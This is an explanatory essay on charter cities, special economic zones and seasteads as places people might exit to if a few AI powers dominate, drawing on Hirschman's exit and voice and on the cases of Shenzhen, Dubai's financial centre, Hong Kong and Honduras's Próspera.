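# Charter cities, special economic zones and seasteads as places to exit to in a world of a few AI powers

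## What are charter cities, special economic zones and seasteads?

A special economic zone is an area inside a state where some economic rules, most often those on customs and taxes, differ from those in the rest of the country. A charter city is a new city with wide powers, granted by a state, to make its own rules and institutions. A seastead is a permanent dwelling or settlement at sea whose builders hope for political autonomy. All three are new jurisdictions, places with their own rules, but people have wanted them for different reasons. Governments mostly set up zones to attract investment and jobs. The economist Paul Romer, who proposed charter cities in 2009, wanted poor people to have somewhere better governed to move to. Seasteaders were more interested in inventing new kinds of government. Cato Unbound, an online magazine, describes their idea as a blank slate where successful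 models of government would attract residents and unsuccessful ones would fail.

AI may give people another reason to want such places. If a few states and companies come to control the most capable AI systems, people who dislike how those powers run things may want to live elsewhere. Whether a new city or a platform at sea could be that place depends on how much freedom it gets and who can take that freedom away.

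### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual vocabulary for this subject in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a state can leave it (exit), or stay and try to change it by voting, protest or persuasion (voice). Hirschman wrote little about states in the book, but discussed them at length in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978).

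Hirschman's first cases are peoples who had no state. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families who found a chief too demanding, or bad at finding food, left and joined another band. Mbuti bands in the Central African rainforest settled serious quarrels by splitting up when they moved camp. Hirschman noticed that his clearest examples came from thinly populated forest and savannah, where a group that left could still feed itself. Such open land keeps exit attractive and seems to stop larger political units from forming, but he did not claim this as a general law, because other scholars had plausibly linked abundant land to slavery.

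People who want to exit need somewhere to go, and states now claim nearly all the habitable land on Earth. Anyone who wants to start a new jurisdiction has to ask a state for part of its territory or build at sea.

Exit also affects the place people leave, sometimes for the worse. Montesquieu thought that merchants who could send their wealth abroad by bill of exchange had forced rulers to govern more wisely. Hirschman was less optimistic about modern capital flight, because capital often leaves countries that plan to tax the privileged, which makes reform harder. Emigration can also weaken voice, meaning pressure for change from within. In Italy before the First World War, the socialist vote tended to be lower where emigration was higher. Moving also takes money, so some people can leave more easily than others.

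Small states are the most vulnerable to people leaving, and they have reacted in very different ways. Ireland adopted a national economic plan in 1958 to give people a reason to stay, while East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop them from leaving.

The freedom to leave did not protect the forest peoples from outsiders. Hirschman wrote that their societies turned out to be "no match" for centralised ones that were perhaps less efficient but more powerful. A charter city or seastead could likewise be an excellent place to live and still be unable to hold off a stronger neighbour.

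### How much autonomy, and who can take it back

New jurisdictions differ mainly in how far they govern themselves, and range from duty-free industrial parks to would-be countries.

| Degree of autonomy | What the place decides for itself | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and tax relief | Very little; the host state grants exemptions | The host's government or legislature, usually by ordinary law or decree |
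| Separate commercial law and courts | Rules on companies, contracts and employment, and who judges disputes | The host's legislature, or whoever can amend its constitution if the arrangement rests on that |
| General self-government under a host state | Most law, policing, taxes and administration | The host, by constitutional amendment, a ruling of its highest court, or force |
| Claimed statehood | Everything, in principle | No host; other states can refuse recognition, blockade the place or occupy it |

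Most special economic zones belong in the top row. In Engineering News' *Charter cities can enable well-functioning institutions, better business*, Mark Lutter of the Charter Cities Institute, a nonprofit that promotes such cities, says a zone typically serves a single industry and makes small improvements to government, such as tax incentives or a single office for permits, while a charter city writes its commercial law from scratch. The Charter Cities Institute (2021) adds that a charter city covers enough land for a city to grow and houses many kinds of business. The boundary is blurry in practice. Shenzhen, in southern China, began as a special economic zone, but Romer (2010), in *Technologies, Rules, and Progress*, treats it as a model for charter cities.

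Charter cities fall between separate commercial law and general self-government. In *Introduction to Charter Cities*, Mason and Lutter (2020) want the host country to hand over all authority except criminal law, international treaties and the constitution, though they expect that the first such cities will probably get less. Honduras's law on Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs) went further on paper. According to Good Authority, a political science site, it entitled each zone to its own laws, police, tax collection and courts, with no appeal to the national Supreme Court. Próspera is the best-known city founded under that law.

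Which row a seastead belongs in depends on where it floats. One that floats in a country's territorial waters by agreement has a host state, which can reverse its decision just as it can on land. Only a settlement beyond national waters could plausibly claim to be a state, and it would lack recognition, meaning that existing states would not accept it as one.

A host can also ruin a zone without repealing anything. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Charter Cities*, the transcript of a public interview from early 2011, Romer gave the example of a large industrial park that Singapore developed on the Indonesian island of Batam. The park did well until Indonesia changed parts of its labour regulation, which, in Romer's account, made the investment unviable. He also repeated a story about a Singaporean site near Shanghai where a pile of dirt blocked the road. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's leader,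 supposedly telephoned Deng Xiaoping to ask who could move it, and Deng had no idea. The story is hearsay, but it illustrates why a legal guarantee may not be enough. A zone needs roads, workers and permits, and local officials can interfere with all of these while the charter stays in force.

A modest customs zone gives its host little reason to attack it. A city with its own police and courts has more to lose and may provoke more resentment, so the scale is not a ranking by safety.

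### Romer's proposal and the foreign guarantor

In the TED talk *Why the world needs charter cities*, Romer (2009) proposed city-sized zones governed by a coalition of nations. Poor countries often fail to adopt old, cheap technologies such as piped water and electric light, and Romer blamed local rules. He argued that changing those rules across a whole country is hard, partly because each political side fears that the other will capture any new authority. In his view, a new city avoids this fight because it can start with new rules and let people choose whether to come.

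Fuller's *Charter Cities Basics* lists three requirements for a charter city: a city-sized piece of uninhabited land that a government offers voluntarily, a charter that sets out the rules, and freedom for residents to move in or out. The land has to be empty so that nobody comes under rules they did not choose. Romer had in mind about a thousand square kilometres, with a port, an airport and a power system, because he thought ordinary zones depended too much on their surroundings. The city would pay for its police and schools from the rise in its land value.

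In an interview with the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, Romer described three roles for countries. A host provides land, a source provides people, and a guarantor assures everyone that the charter will be respected. One country can fill more than one role. India could fill all three, with the central government holding its states and private investors to their agreements. Brazil could be host and guarantor for a city of Haitian migrants. But Romer thought a foreign guarantor would be critical for a small country with weak institutions. He compared the arrangement to a mortgage, where a bank lends to a stranger because a judge can take the house if the borrower stops paying. Honduras could not credibly promise investors fifty years of stable rules on its own, so it would give some of its sovereignty to outsiders who could. The guarantor would also restrain investors,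 such as a water company that tried to charge two and a half times the agreed price once it had a monopoly.

Residents might not vote under this plan, at least at first. Voters in the guarantor country would hold the officials to account, much as British voters did for Hong Kong after the Second World War. Fuller suggests that the guarantor's role could be temporary, with a referendum after some years on whether to return the city to its host. Romer replied to the charge of colonialism that letting a Haitian family live in Vancouver without citizenship does not colonise them, because they choose to go.

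That reply has some merit, but it relies heavily on people's choice to move. Sandefur and Vaishnav (2012), in *Imagine There's No Country*, point out that moving a family across a border is a very heavy burden, and that people rarely accept free movement as a substitute for the vote. Romer did insist that residents must be able to leave in practice as well as in law. But someone who has bought a flat and put children in school can't leave as easily as a shopper can switch grocers.

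Finding a guarantor has turned out to be the hardest part. Honduras amended its constitution in January 2011 to allow a city on Romer's model, but by mid-2012 no foreign government had agreed to guarantee the whole charter, though Mauritius had agreed in principle to provide a final court of appeal. To make up for this, the Honduran law required any change to be approved by two thirds of Congress and by a referendum among the city's residents. Sandefur and Vaishnav doubted that this would hold in a country that had seen five successful coups between 1954 and 1978 and another in 2009.

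It is also unclear what a guarantor would do if the host broke its word. When the interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations asked whether a rich country would fight for such an enclave, Romer pointed to Kuwait, where Iraq's invasion crossed a clear line and the world mobilised against it. This comparison seems to overstate a charter city's protection, because Kuwait was a recognised state, whereas a charter city would stand on its host's own territory. A president who sent police into the city might break a treaty, but would not clearly be invading another country.

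Later advocates mostly gave up on the foreign guarantor. Mason and Lutter call it neither desirable nor politically feasible, and prefer a private developer in partnership with the host country, which keeps its sovereignty. This makes a city much easier to start, but it also removes the only party in Romer's design with the standing, and perhaps the strength, to hold the host to its promises.

Another proposal is the fully private city, where an owner sets the rules in the hope of profit, as a shopping mall does for its tenants. Romer rejected this idea in *Why I Wouldn’t Live in a Privately Run City*. He was less troubled by the missing vote than by the lack of a judiciary independent of the executive, and he did not believe that the threat of residents leaving would discipline the people in charge. PanAm Post's *Why I Would Like to Live in a Privately Run City* (2014) answered that Romer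 was comparing private rule with an idealised form of public rule, and cited the New York police, who had been stopping about 500,000 people a year. It argued that an owner whose income depends on the city's prosperity would have good reason to provide fair courts, since any hint of injustice would scare off investors. It also gave the example of medieval Maghribi traders, who enforced contracts without a state by refusing to deal with anyone who cheated.

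The point about public police is fair. The medieval example is weaker because it shows merchants disciplining each other rather than subjects disciplining a ruler. The investment argument also works best while the city is new and everyone can still go elsewhere. Once people have built factories and homes there, the owner has less reason to fear that they will leave.

### A world with few AI powers

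An AI power, or AI pole, is a state, alone or together with its leading companies, that controls frontier AI and much of the compute behind it. Frontier AI means the most capable systems of the day, and compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run them.

Suppose there are only two or three AI powers, and every other large country depends on their systems for defence, banking, medicine and administration. Someone who moved to another country would get a new passport and a different tax rate, but the same few systems might still determine whether they could get a loan or what the police knew about them. There would be as many states as before, but they would differ less from one another.

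How far this would go is uncertain. Countries that buy the same aircraft and run the same office software have kept very different laws, and the same might be true of AI. The choice would narrow significantly only if suppliers attached conditions to access, or if the systems pushed every user's institutions in one direction. Hirschman warned of a milder form of this in 1978. He wrote that a dominant country may impose its preferences on public opinion around the world, so that people elsewhere come to rate its achievements above those of their own country.

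He also thought that a lack of exit could strengthen voice. Owners of capital in the largest countries, who feel they have nowhere else to go, work to influence policy at home and make concessions where reform is needed. But this requires some say over whoever holds power. A citizen of a country that rents its AI from abroad has no vote in the country that supplies it, and could end up with little exit or voice.

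The most serious version of the worry is value lock-in, in which one set of values shapes the future and can no longer be revised. *What is lock-in?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects several definitions. In one, by the physicist Jess Riedel, values are locked in if a single AI decision-maker is at the top of the world order and its values do not change. The lock-in would be incomplete if any community could keep living by other values out of that decision-maker's reach.

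A new jurisdiction is an exit option in this sense only if people can enter it, it can set its own rules, and it can keep those rules against its host and outside powers. Sandefur and Vaishnav reported that the Honduran plan of 2011 reserved 90 percent of jobs for Hondurans and subjected foreigners to immigration screening, which would have kept out many of the migrants Romer had in mind. An ordinary customs zone may admit workers from anywhere but still not qualify, because it can set hardly any rules of its own. A host can override a zone's rules by repealing a law or sending in the police, while an AI power could apply pressure from a distance by refusing to sell chips or cutting off access to a model.

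## What do Shenzhen, Dubai and Hong Kong show about zones inside a state?

Special economic zones are common, but few of them differ much from the country around them. *Defining 'free zones'* puts the number at 5,400 in 147 countries in 2019, with more than 1,400 created in the previous five years or so. Shenzhen and the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own commercial law and courts, differed much more from their surroundings than most zones do. Hong Kong is a "special administrative region" of China rather than an economic zone, and a treaty promised it fifty years of self-government in nearly everything except defence and foreign affairs. All three places grew rich, but their host states gave them very different amounts of freedom.

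### Shenzhen

In December 1978 the Chinese Communist Party began to turn away from Maoist economic policy. Officials in Guangdong, the southern province that borders Hong Kong, wanted to move faster than the rest of the country. They started with one project at Shekou, where a company based in Hong Kong planned a yard for breaking up old ships. Beijing approved it in January 1979. That April they asked for wider powers for the coastal provinces and extra exemptions in four cities: Shenzhen, Zhuhai, Shantou and Xiamen. Deng Xiaoping liked the idea and compared the zones to the base areas that the Communists had run before taking power in 1949.

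Some people in the Party opposed the plan. Partly to reassure them, the leadership chose the name "special economic zone" over "special zone", which made clear that the experiments would be economic and not political. The model was the duty-free zone that Ireland had opened at Shannon airport in 1959. Several Chinese leaders went to see it, including the future president Jiang Zemin in 1980.

Shenzhen's zone opened in 1980. Foreign firms there paid less tax and lower customs duties, got cheaper land, and had more freedom to negotiate contracts with their workers. Most of the early money came from ethnic Chinese investors in Hong Kong, Taiwan and Southeast Asia. The zone attracted Hong Kong manufacturers because wages were much lower just across the border, and the port and customers were still close by. By the end of 1990, Guangdong's exports to Hong Kong equalled two thirds of the province's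 industrial output.

Firms in the zones produced mainly for export, but the authorities let foreign investors negotiate to sell some goods inside China in return for handing over technology. Chinese officials called this "trading market for technology."

Shenzhen could also write some of its own legislation, and between 1979 and 1990 it experimented with new laws more than any other zone. Beijing could test a rule on foreign investment for a few years in one city, behind an internal border around the zone, before deciding whether to adopt it nationwide. National law on foreign trade and investment drew heavily on these experiments. The government opened fourteen more coastal cities to foreign investors in 1984, made the island of Hainan a zone in 1988, added the Pudong district of Shanghai in 1990, and began opening the inland provincial capitals in 1992.

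Shenzhen already had about 333,000 people and a GDP of 270 million yuan in 1980, although popular accounts often begin with a fishing village. By 1990 it had 1.68 million people and a GDP of 17.2 billion yuan. Output per person had grown nearly thirteenfold, though inflation probably accounts for part of the increase. Shenzhen's economy was 0.2 percent of the size of Hong Kong's before 1980 and overtook it in 2018.

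Shantou had much the same legal status as Shenzhen and did far worse. *The Research on the Stagnant Development of Shantou Special Economic Zone* (2017) points out that the planners matched each of the original zones with a source of outside money. Shenzhen had Hong Kong and Zhuhai had Macau, while Shantou was supposed to attract investment from its region's many emigrants in Southeast Asia. Shantou's economy grew slowly, and at times shrank, in years when Shenzhen's grew by about 40 percent. The study attributes this to several causes, including culture, politics and the investment environment, so location can't be the whole explanation. But the comparison makes it hard to credit Shenzhen's success to its zone status alone.

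Politically, Shenzhen stayed an ordinary Chinese city under the Communist Party. *Prosper or beggar thy neighbour*, a study of China's free trade zones, describes how the Party has long judged and promoted local officials by the growth they deliver, which makes them compete. A zone gives an ambitious official more room to produce that growth. Officials in Shenzhen therefore had a strong reason to use their freedom well, but they had to please their superiors in the Party. If Beijing had disliked what they did, it could have replaced them without changing the zone's rules.

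Millions of people moved to Shenzhen, much as Romer hoped they would to a charter city, but most never became full members of the city. In 2000, less than 30 percent of its 4.33 million people were permanent residents, and most of the others were rural migrant workers without local household registration. The sociologist Pun Ngai has described how Shenzhen's factories depended on young rural women who worked very long hours for low pay. Other researchers have found that unmarried women became much more independent by moving, because they had their own savings and lived far from the relatives who expected them to marry early. Moving to Shenzhen gave these women an exit from village and family, though not from the Chinese state.

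### How much growth do zones cause?

Shenzhen boomed after it became a zone, but it might have grown quickly anyway, because it lay next to one of the world's largest ports just as China was opening to trade. To measure the zone's own effect, economists need to estimate how Shenzhen would have grown without it.

The usual method is called difference-in-differences. A researcher measures the change in a zone, such as the growth of its output, and subtracts the change over the same years in similar places without a zone:

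estimated effect = (change in the zone) − (change in the comparison places)

This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a national boom. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy.

If output in a zone grows by 30 percent while output in comparison towns grows by 20 percent, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. But if the government chose the site for its good harbour, and output there would have grown by 28 percent without the zone, the policy added only 2 points. Picking promising sites therefore makes zones look more effective than they are. The bias can also go the other way, because many governments put zones in poor regions that need jobs, where growth would have been slow anyway.

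A different problem arises when a zone draws factories from its neighbours. If one of two equal-sized towns becomes a zone and attracts factories from the other, it might grow by 30 percent and its neighbour by 20, when each would otherwise have grown by 25. Comparing the two again gives an effect of 10 points, but the zone has gained only 5, its neighbour has lost 5, and the country as a whole has gained nothing.

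Zones can also help their neighbours, in which case comparing the two underestimates the zone's effect. *Three's a crowd* (2026) examines a zone in Campania, in southern Italy, where the state gave tax incentives to particular industries in particular places. A researcher could compare the favoured firms with firms in other industries inside the zone, or with firms in the same industry outside it, but the policy may have indirectly affected either group. When a new factory opens, for example, builders and hauliers get more work even if they receive no tax credit. The paper cites research on a similar zone in Apulia that found gains of this kind in transport and logistics, although the scheme excluded both industries.

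Estimates of the effects of China's zones depend heavily on the method used. *Difference-in-Differences under Local Dependence on Networks* (2026) uses data on Chinese villages in 2004, before some of them became part of a zone, and in 2008, afterwards. It tries to separate a zone's direct effect on capital, employment and output in its own village from its effects on other villages. The direct effects were positive, and larger in villages with fewer zones around them, but their size is much less certain. A method that gives more weight to comparison villages resembling the zone villages put the average direct effect at 0.2318 on a logarithmic scale, or about 26 percent. Another method, which combines such weights with a statistical model of the outcome, put it at 0.0283, or about 3 percent. The paper suggests that the models' specification or the limited sample size may explain the gap.

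*The Impact of Industrial Zone* (Han, 2023) studied China's national high-tech zones using data on 287 cities from 2000 to 2020 and differences in when cities got their zones. Han thinks the zones' effect likely comes from financial support, the clustering of industry, and spillovers. None of these requires a zone to have better laws than the rest of the country. If much of the benefit comes from public money, zones provide less evidence about the value of new rules than advocates of charter cities might hope.

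*Have China’s Pilot Free Trade Zones Improved Green Total Factor Productivity?* reports that most studies find that zones encourage growth and innovation, while some find misallocated resources, tax evasion and a wider gap between rich and poor. It seems reasonable to believe that zones in China raised local economic activity, but not to give a single figure for how much.

These comparisons may also miss Shenzhen's most important contribution. When Beijing copied a rule from Shenzhen into national law, cities without zones benefited too. Subtracting their growth from Shenzhen's removes that benefit from the estimate, so a zone whose rules helped the whole country could appear almost worthless.

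Outside China, many zones have struggled with much more basic problems. *Towards a set of standards and norms for successful special economic zones in Africa*, a November 2026 report by the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa, found persistent low occupancy, weak infrastructure, uncertain regulation and a lack of finance. Firms in the zones also bought few of their supplies locally. Some zones in Southeast Asia now house illegal online casinos and fraud operations. Loosening the rules in a zone won't do much good if the host can't supply electricity or police the place.

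All of this research measures things like output, jobs and investment. A zone could do well on all of them without giving its residents more freedom.

### Dubai's imported commercial law

Dubai went beyond tax breaks and gave a small district a different legal system. Dubai, which one family has ruled since 1833, is one of seven emirates in a federation, the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Courts in the UAE generally follow civil law, in which judges apply written codes and are not bound by precedent. Many international banks and investors are more used to English common law, which relies heavily on earlier court decisions.

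Dubai needed federal permission before it could offer them that. In September 2004 federal legislation authorised the emirates to create the legal structures for international financial centres. The ruler of Dubai then enacted one law that gave the new centre a governing authority, a financial regulator and a judicial body, and another that set up its courts, which began work in 2006. The centre counts as an independent jurisdiction under the UAE's constitution, so its separate law doesn't depend only on officials' discretion.

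The centre has its own rules on companies, contracts, employment, insolvency, trusts and data protection within its 110 hectares. The rules are in English, and English law settles points they leave unclear. Most of the judges come from England, Australia and other common-law countries, and the chief justice since 2024, Wayne Martin, is Australian. Since 2011, people and firms with no connection to the centre have been able to use its courts if both sides of a dispute agree. This is an unusual form of exit, because people can take a contract out of the local legal system without moving themselves.

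The state kept control of criminal law and immigration. The centre's courts also cannot hear family cases, although a service created in 2014 lets non-Muslims register wills. A bank clerk in the district can take a claim for unpaid wages to a judge trained in London or Sydney, but if the police arrest the clerk, the case goes to Dubai's public prosecutor and the ordinary Dubai courts. The clerk also needs the state's permission to live in the country.

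This division has suited both sides. Over 3,000 companies had set up in the centre by 2022, and the ruler gave up very little political power to get them, since nobody in the district elects a legislature that might challenge him. Companies there have a fifty-year guarantee of zero tax on their profits, but the government that gave the guarantee could also break it.

Abu Dhabi, the neighbouring emirate, later built a similar centre on Al Maryah Island. In 2023 the UAE's cabinet extended it to the much larger Al Reem Island, and businesses already there had to switch to the centre's licences by the end of 2024. They may have welcomed the change, but they had not chosen it. Romer's requirement of empty land was meant to prevent this. A host that can redraw a zone's boundary can bring people under the zone's rules, or presumably take them out from under those rules, without their consent.

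Foreign judges bring credibility because they have reputations to lose elsewhere, but this also makes them sensitive to politics at home. In 2022 two retired senior Irish judges, Frank Clarke and Peter Kelly, joined the centre's courts and resigned within days, after critics in Ireland, including the Labour Party leader, objected. The courts carried on without them. But if many judges left at once, the centre's law would become much less attractive to foreigners, even if its statutes stayed the same.

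Separate law doesn't protect a zone from outside attack, either. During the Iran war of 2026, debris from a drone damaged a building in the financial centre. The centre's security depends entirely on the UAE's armed forces, allies and enemies.

### Hong Kong and the treaty

Hong Kong had far more political freedom to lose. Britain took Hong Kong Island in 1842 and a piece of the mainland in 1860, and in 1898 it leased the much larger New Territories for 99 years. As the end of the lease approached, investors became nervous about owning property there. Britain and China began formal talks in 1982.

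Britain had little bargaining power. It could not have defended Hong Kong, and it could not sensibly have kept the island while returning the land where most of the industry was. According to Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, Deng told her, "I could walk in and take the whole lot this afternoon." She later pointed out that China could have turned off the water instead of invading. The people of Hong Kong had no seat at the talks. In opinion polls, 85 percent said they wanted the territory to stay British.

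Britain and China signed the Joint Declaration in December 1984. Under it, China would take over Hong Kong on 1 July 1997 and leave its way of life unchanged for fifty years. The territory would keep its own laws, courts, currency, customs border, immigration controls and passports, along with freedom of speech, assembly and religion. Its own government would be responsible for public order. China put these promises into the Basic Law, a national law of 1990 that serves as Hong Kong's constitution.

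On paper this was a stronger guarantee than any charter city has had. It was a treaty registered with the UN between two recognised states, both permanent members of the Security Council, and Britain had a direct historical stake in Hong Kong. But it included no way to make China comply. The treaty created a joint group of diplomats, but limited it to consultation and gave it no power to supervise Hong Kong's government. The group's mandate ended on 1 January 2000, with more than 47 of the promised 50 years still to run.

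For some years China mostly kept its word. It reversed the last British democratic reforms but otherwise left Hong Kong's daily government much as it was. Still, there were early signs that Beijing had the final authority. In 1999 Hong Kong's highest court issued a ruling that the local government said could let 1.6 million people from the mainland settle there. The government asked Beijing for help, and the standing committee of China's legislature overrode the court by reinterpreting the Basic Law. Many residents may have welcomed the result, but Beijing could use the same power for very different purposes.

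The Basic Law requires Hong Kong to pass its own laws against treason, secession, sedition and subversion. When the local government tried to do so in 2003, half a million people marched against the bill, and the government withdrew it. Residents still had what Hirschman calls voice, since they could change policy by protesting.

In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong without a vote in the territory's own legislature. Hong Kong's Basic Law allows this by letting Beijing add certain national laws to an annex. The National People's Congress voted 2,878 to 1 on 28 May to prepare the law, and its standing committee passed it unanimously on 30 June, with effect from that night. In 2021 Beijing reduced the number of legislative seats that the public elects. When the local government introduced its own further security law in 2024, the new legislature approved it in eleven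 days by 89 votes to none.

China's government denies that it broke the treaty. It treats Hong Kong as an internal matter and has maintained since 2014 that the Joint Declaration ceased to have legal effect after the handover. That claim is hard to accept, because a promise to leave Hong Kong's system alone for fifty years after 1997 makes no sense if it expires on the day of the handover. China can also point out that Hong Kong had failed for more than twenty years to pass the security laws that the Basic Law required. This argument is stronger, but under the Basic Law Hong Kong was supposed to write those laws itself.

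Britain called the security law a serious breach, and since 2021 it has considered China to be in a "state of ongoing non-compliance". The United States imposed sanctions on 34 people. Neither response reversed anything. Thatcher had understood in 1982 that Britain could not stop China by force, and by 2020 the gap in power was much wider. Romer's foreign guarantor would have faced the same difficulty with any strong host. Hong Kong doesn't prove that a guarantor is always useless, since a rich country could pressure Honduras more easily than China. But it does suggest that a guarantor's value depends on what it would be willing and able to do if the host broke its promise.

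Britain could still let people in. When it negotiated the treaty, it had created a special nationality for Hong Kong residents that gave them no right to live in Britain. After the security law, it offered people with that status residence and a path to citizenship. The offer was valuable to those who could use it, and it angered China, which stopped recognising their British passports as travel documents. But Britain had promised to help preserve Hong Kong's freedom, and ended up helping people leave instead. The security law also applies, by its terms, anywhere in the world, so even those who left may not be entirely beyond its reach.

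### Economic autonomy without political autonomy

Shenzhen and Dubai's financial centre never had much political freedom, and their economic privileges have lasted for decades. Hong Kong had a lively press, large protests and partly free elections, and Beijing restricted these freedoms but let it keep its own currency and customs border. The simplest explanation is that unusual commercial rules make a ruler richer, while unusual political freedoms may produce people who want to replace him. In these cases, the host's interest in the money seems to have protected commerce better than a treaty protected political rights, though that doesn't establish that it is enough to protect a zone.

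These are only three cases, they are famous because they succeeded, and both host states, China and the United Arab Emirates, are authoritarian. A democratic host might readily tolerate protest in a zone but object more strongly to its tax breaks.

Politics is also hard to keep out of business altogether. In 2000 a senior mainland official in Hong Kong warned journalists not to report news about Taiwan's newly elected president, who favoured independence. Another advised businesspeople not to deal with Taiwanese who shared that view. Even where contract law is excellent, the government may object to a company's customers because of their politics.

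This distinction limits how far a zone can help someone escape the influence of an AI power. A district like Dubai's could write its own rules on how banks use AI to decide on loans, or on what employers may do with their workers' data. It could not choose which AI systems the police use or admit someone the host's border system had rejected, because the host state controls policing and the border. If the host rents those systems from an AI power, people in the district are subject to them too, regardless of its own commercial law.

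Shenzhen and Hong Kong are in a harder position because their host state, China, is one of the most likely AI powers. A firm there may get lower taxes or a separate currency, but a resident who objects to how the state uses AI has to move elsewhere.

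## How was Próspera created, and how is it governed?

Próspera is a private city under construction on Roatán, a Honduran island in the Caribbean that depends mainly on tourism. Honduras let an American company write most of the city's rules, collect its taxes and hold a veto over its council. This went much further than Dubai, whose ruler imported foreign commercial law but kept control of the district that uses it. Honduras had to amend its constitution twice to allow this, and the way it did so is a large part of why many Hondurans never accepted the result.

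### From Romer's plan to the ZEDE law

Romer tried Madagascar first. President Marc Ravalomanana considered two charter cities after meeting him in 2008, but the plan ended when Ravalomanana lost power. Honduras seemed more promising. Porfirio Lobo had won the presidency in November 2009, a few months after the army removed his predecessor, Manuel Zelaya. About 70 percent of Hondurans were poor, and Lobo wanted foreign investment. The constitutional amendment of early 2011 allowed what the government called special development regions, or REDs, from their Spanish initials.

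Private developers came forward well before any guarantor country did. One was Patri Friedman, a former Google engineer who had started the Seasteading Institute in 2008 to promote settlements at sea. He co-founded a company to build a self-governing city in Honduras. Romer was to chair a transparency committee to oversee the scheme, but he resigned in September 2012, after the government agency in charge signed agreements with developers without the committee's knowledge. He seems to have had little choice, since the committee was supposed to reassure outsiders that nobody was making secret deals.

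The Supreme Court ended the first attempt a month later. Opponents had gone to court accusing the plan's supporters of treason, and the judges ruled that the REDs violated national sovereignty because Honduran law would not apply inside them. The two-thirds vote and local referendum that protected the scheme from a later Congress did not protect it from the court. Friedman's company closed before the end of October.

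In December 2012 Congress dismissed four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber. Its stated reason was a ruling against a law to purge the police. But the same four had also voted against the charter cities, and their removal cleared the way for a second attempt. Congress amended the constitution again in January 2013 and passed the law on Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs) later that year. The reconstituted court upheld the new zones in 2014.

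Supporters of the zones could now say that the highest court had approved them. But the ruling protected the zones less than it seemed to, because a later Congress could also replace the judges and get a different answer.

The zones' political sponsors also became a liability. Juan Orlando Hernández, who led Congress in 2012 and succeeded Lobo as president in 2014, was unpopular by the time he left office. An American jury convicted him of drug trafficking in 2024, and President Trump later pardoned him. His unpopularity and conviction made it easy for opponents to describe the zones as the work of a criminal government, though neither shows that the zones themselves were corrupt.

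### Which powers passed to the zones?

The ZEDE law kept the REDs' basic idea but changed the division of powers. The judges had objected that Honduran law would not apply in the regions, so the new amendment listed matters that national law would always govern.

| Matter | Who decides in a ZEDE |
|---|---|
| Defence, foreign relations, elections, passports and identity papers | Honduras |
| Criminal law | Honduras |
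| Civil and commercial law | The zone, with the oversight committee's approval |
| Taxes | The zone, which sets aside 12 percent of the revenue for national development |
| Police and administration | The zone |
| Courts | Special courts for the zone, with judges whom the oversight committee proposes; parties can also use private arbitration |

Honduras therefore still governs people in a zone for many purposes. They travel on the passports they already had, and murder there is a crime under Honduran law. But a zone's rules on contracts, property, companies, employment and professional licences can differ from those in the rest of the country.

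The Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices oversees the zones. Lobo's government appointed its 21 original members, most of them foreigners, including the American anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist. The committee approves each zone's internal regulations and gives it policy guidance. It also appoints each zone's technical secretary, who heads the zone's administration and represents it legally.

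This committee was the closest thing in the new law to Romer's foreign guarantor, but it was a poor substitute. It didn't have voters or armed forces behind it, as a guarantor country would. It could refuse to approve a bad rule, but its members could do little more than protest if Honduras turned against the zones. The zones' residents also had no vote on who sat on the committee.

Residents had to approve a zone in a referendum, but Congress exempted areas less densely populated than the rural Honduran average. Landowners could also ask a zone to take in their property. A company could therefore buy land from a willing seller and change most of the law that applied to it without asking the neighbours.

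The ZEDE law also allowed a zone to consist of separate properties under common management, rather than the single large site that Romer had imagined. In March 2021 Próspera added land near La Ceiba, a port on the mainland, and called it Port Satuye.

Officials had hoped for larger projects and discussed a farming zone at Peña Blanca, a zone for religious tourism around the basilica of Suyapa in the capital, and a huge port at Amapala on the Pacific. The first two failed to win local support, and the port never got past planning. The three zones that did start, Próspera, Ciudad Morazán and Orquídea, were all private projects.

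Economists at the Universidad Francisco Marroquín, a free-market university in Guatemala, calculated that a ZEDE could reach an output of $36,000 per person by 2050 if it grew like China's special economic zones. The estimate depends entirely on that assumption, and even in China, not every zone grew as fast as Shenzhen.

### Who runs Próspera?

Erick Brimen, a Venezuelan who manages an investment fund, came up with Próspera and runs the company behind it, Honduras Próspera Inc. He applied for a zone in 2017 and bought land on Roatán and the mainland through other companies. Pronomos Capital, a fund that Friedman started in 2019 to finance new cities, invested in the project. The fund's backers include the technology investors Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Balaji Srinivasan.

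Brimen has described Próspera as a "poverty relief initiative". The historian Quinn Slobodian places it among projects that try to put libertarian theory into practice, and Romer himself has criticised its libertarian ideology. These descriptions are compatible, since Brimen may well believe that low taxes and light regulation are the best way to reduce poverty. Investors can agree with him and still expect a profit.

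A person who wants to live in Próspera signs an agreement with it, accepting its rules in return for the rights they set out. In most places, people are subject to the law without signing anything. Supporters of private cities like the contract because a resident can bring a claim if the city breaks it, much as a tenant can against a landlord. Visitors have also signed a "temporary touristic access permit", handed to them by armed guards at the gate, which commits them to following the local legal code.

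A contract of this kind protects people against broken promises, but it protects them less against terms that were bad from the start, because a newcomer can only accept the standard agreement or stay away. A software developer with a second home in Texas can easily refuse, but a construction worker offered a job inside the zone may feel they have little choice.

Próspera's council has nine members. Five win their seats in elections and the company appoints the other four. A decision needs two thirds of the council, which is six votes:

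- The five elected members cannot pass anything unless at least one company appointee joins them.
- The four appointees cannot pass anything unless at least two elected members join them.
- Either side can block the other, but the company needs all four of its appointees to hold together, and the elected side needs four of its five.

On paper, residents have a majority of the seats and can stop the company from changing the rules alone. But the arrangement favours whoever prefers the existing rules, which the company wrote. If residents elected five members who all promised to raise taxes to pay for a public clinic, the company's appointees could still block the increase. Voters cannot remove these appointees, who have every reason to vote together because the same employer chose them.

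Investors would want something close to this. A developer who has spent millions on roads and pipes fears that the first few thousand residents will vote to tax the developer's land, and the veto removes that fear. It also leaves unhappy residents with limited voice, in Hirschman's sense, so they have to rely mainly on exit.

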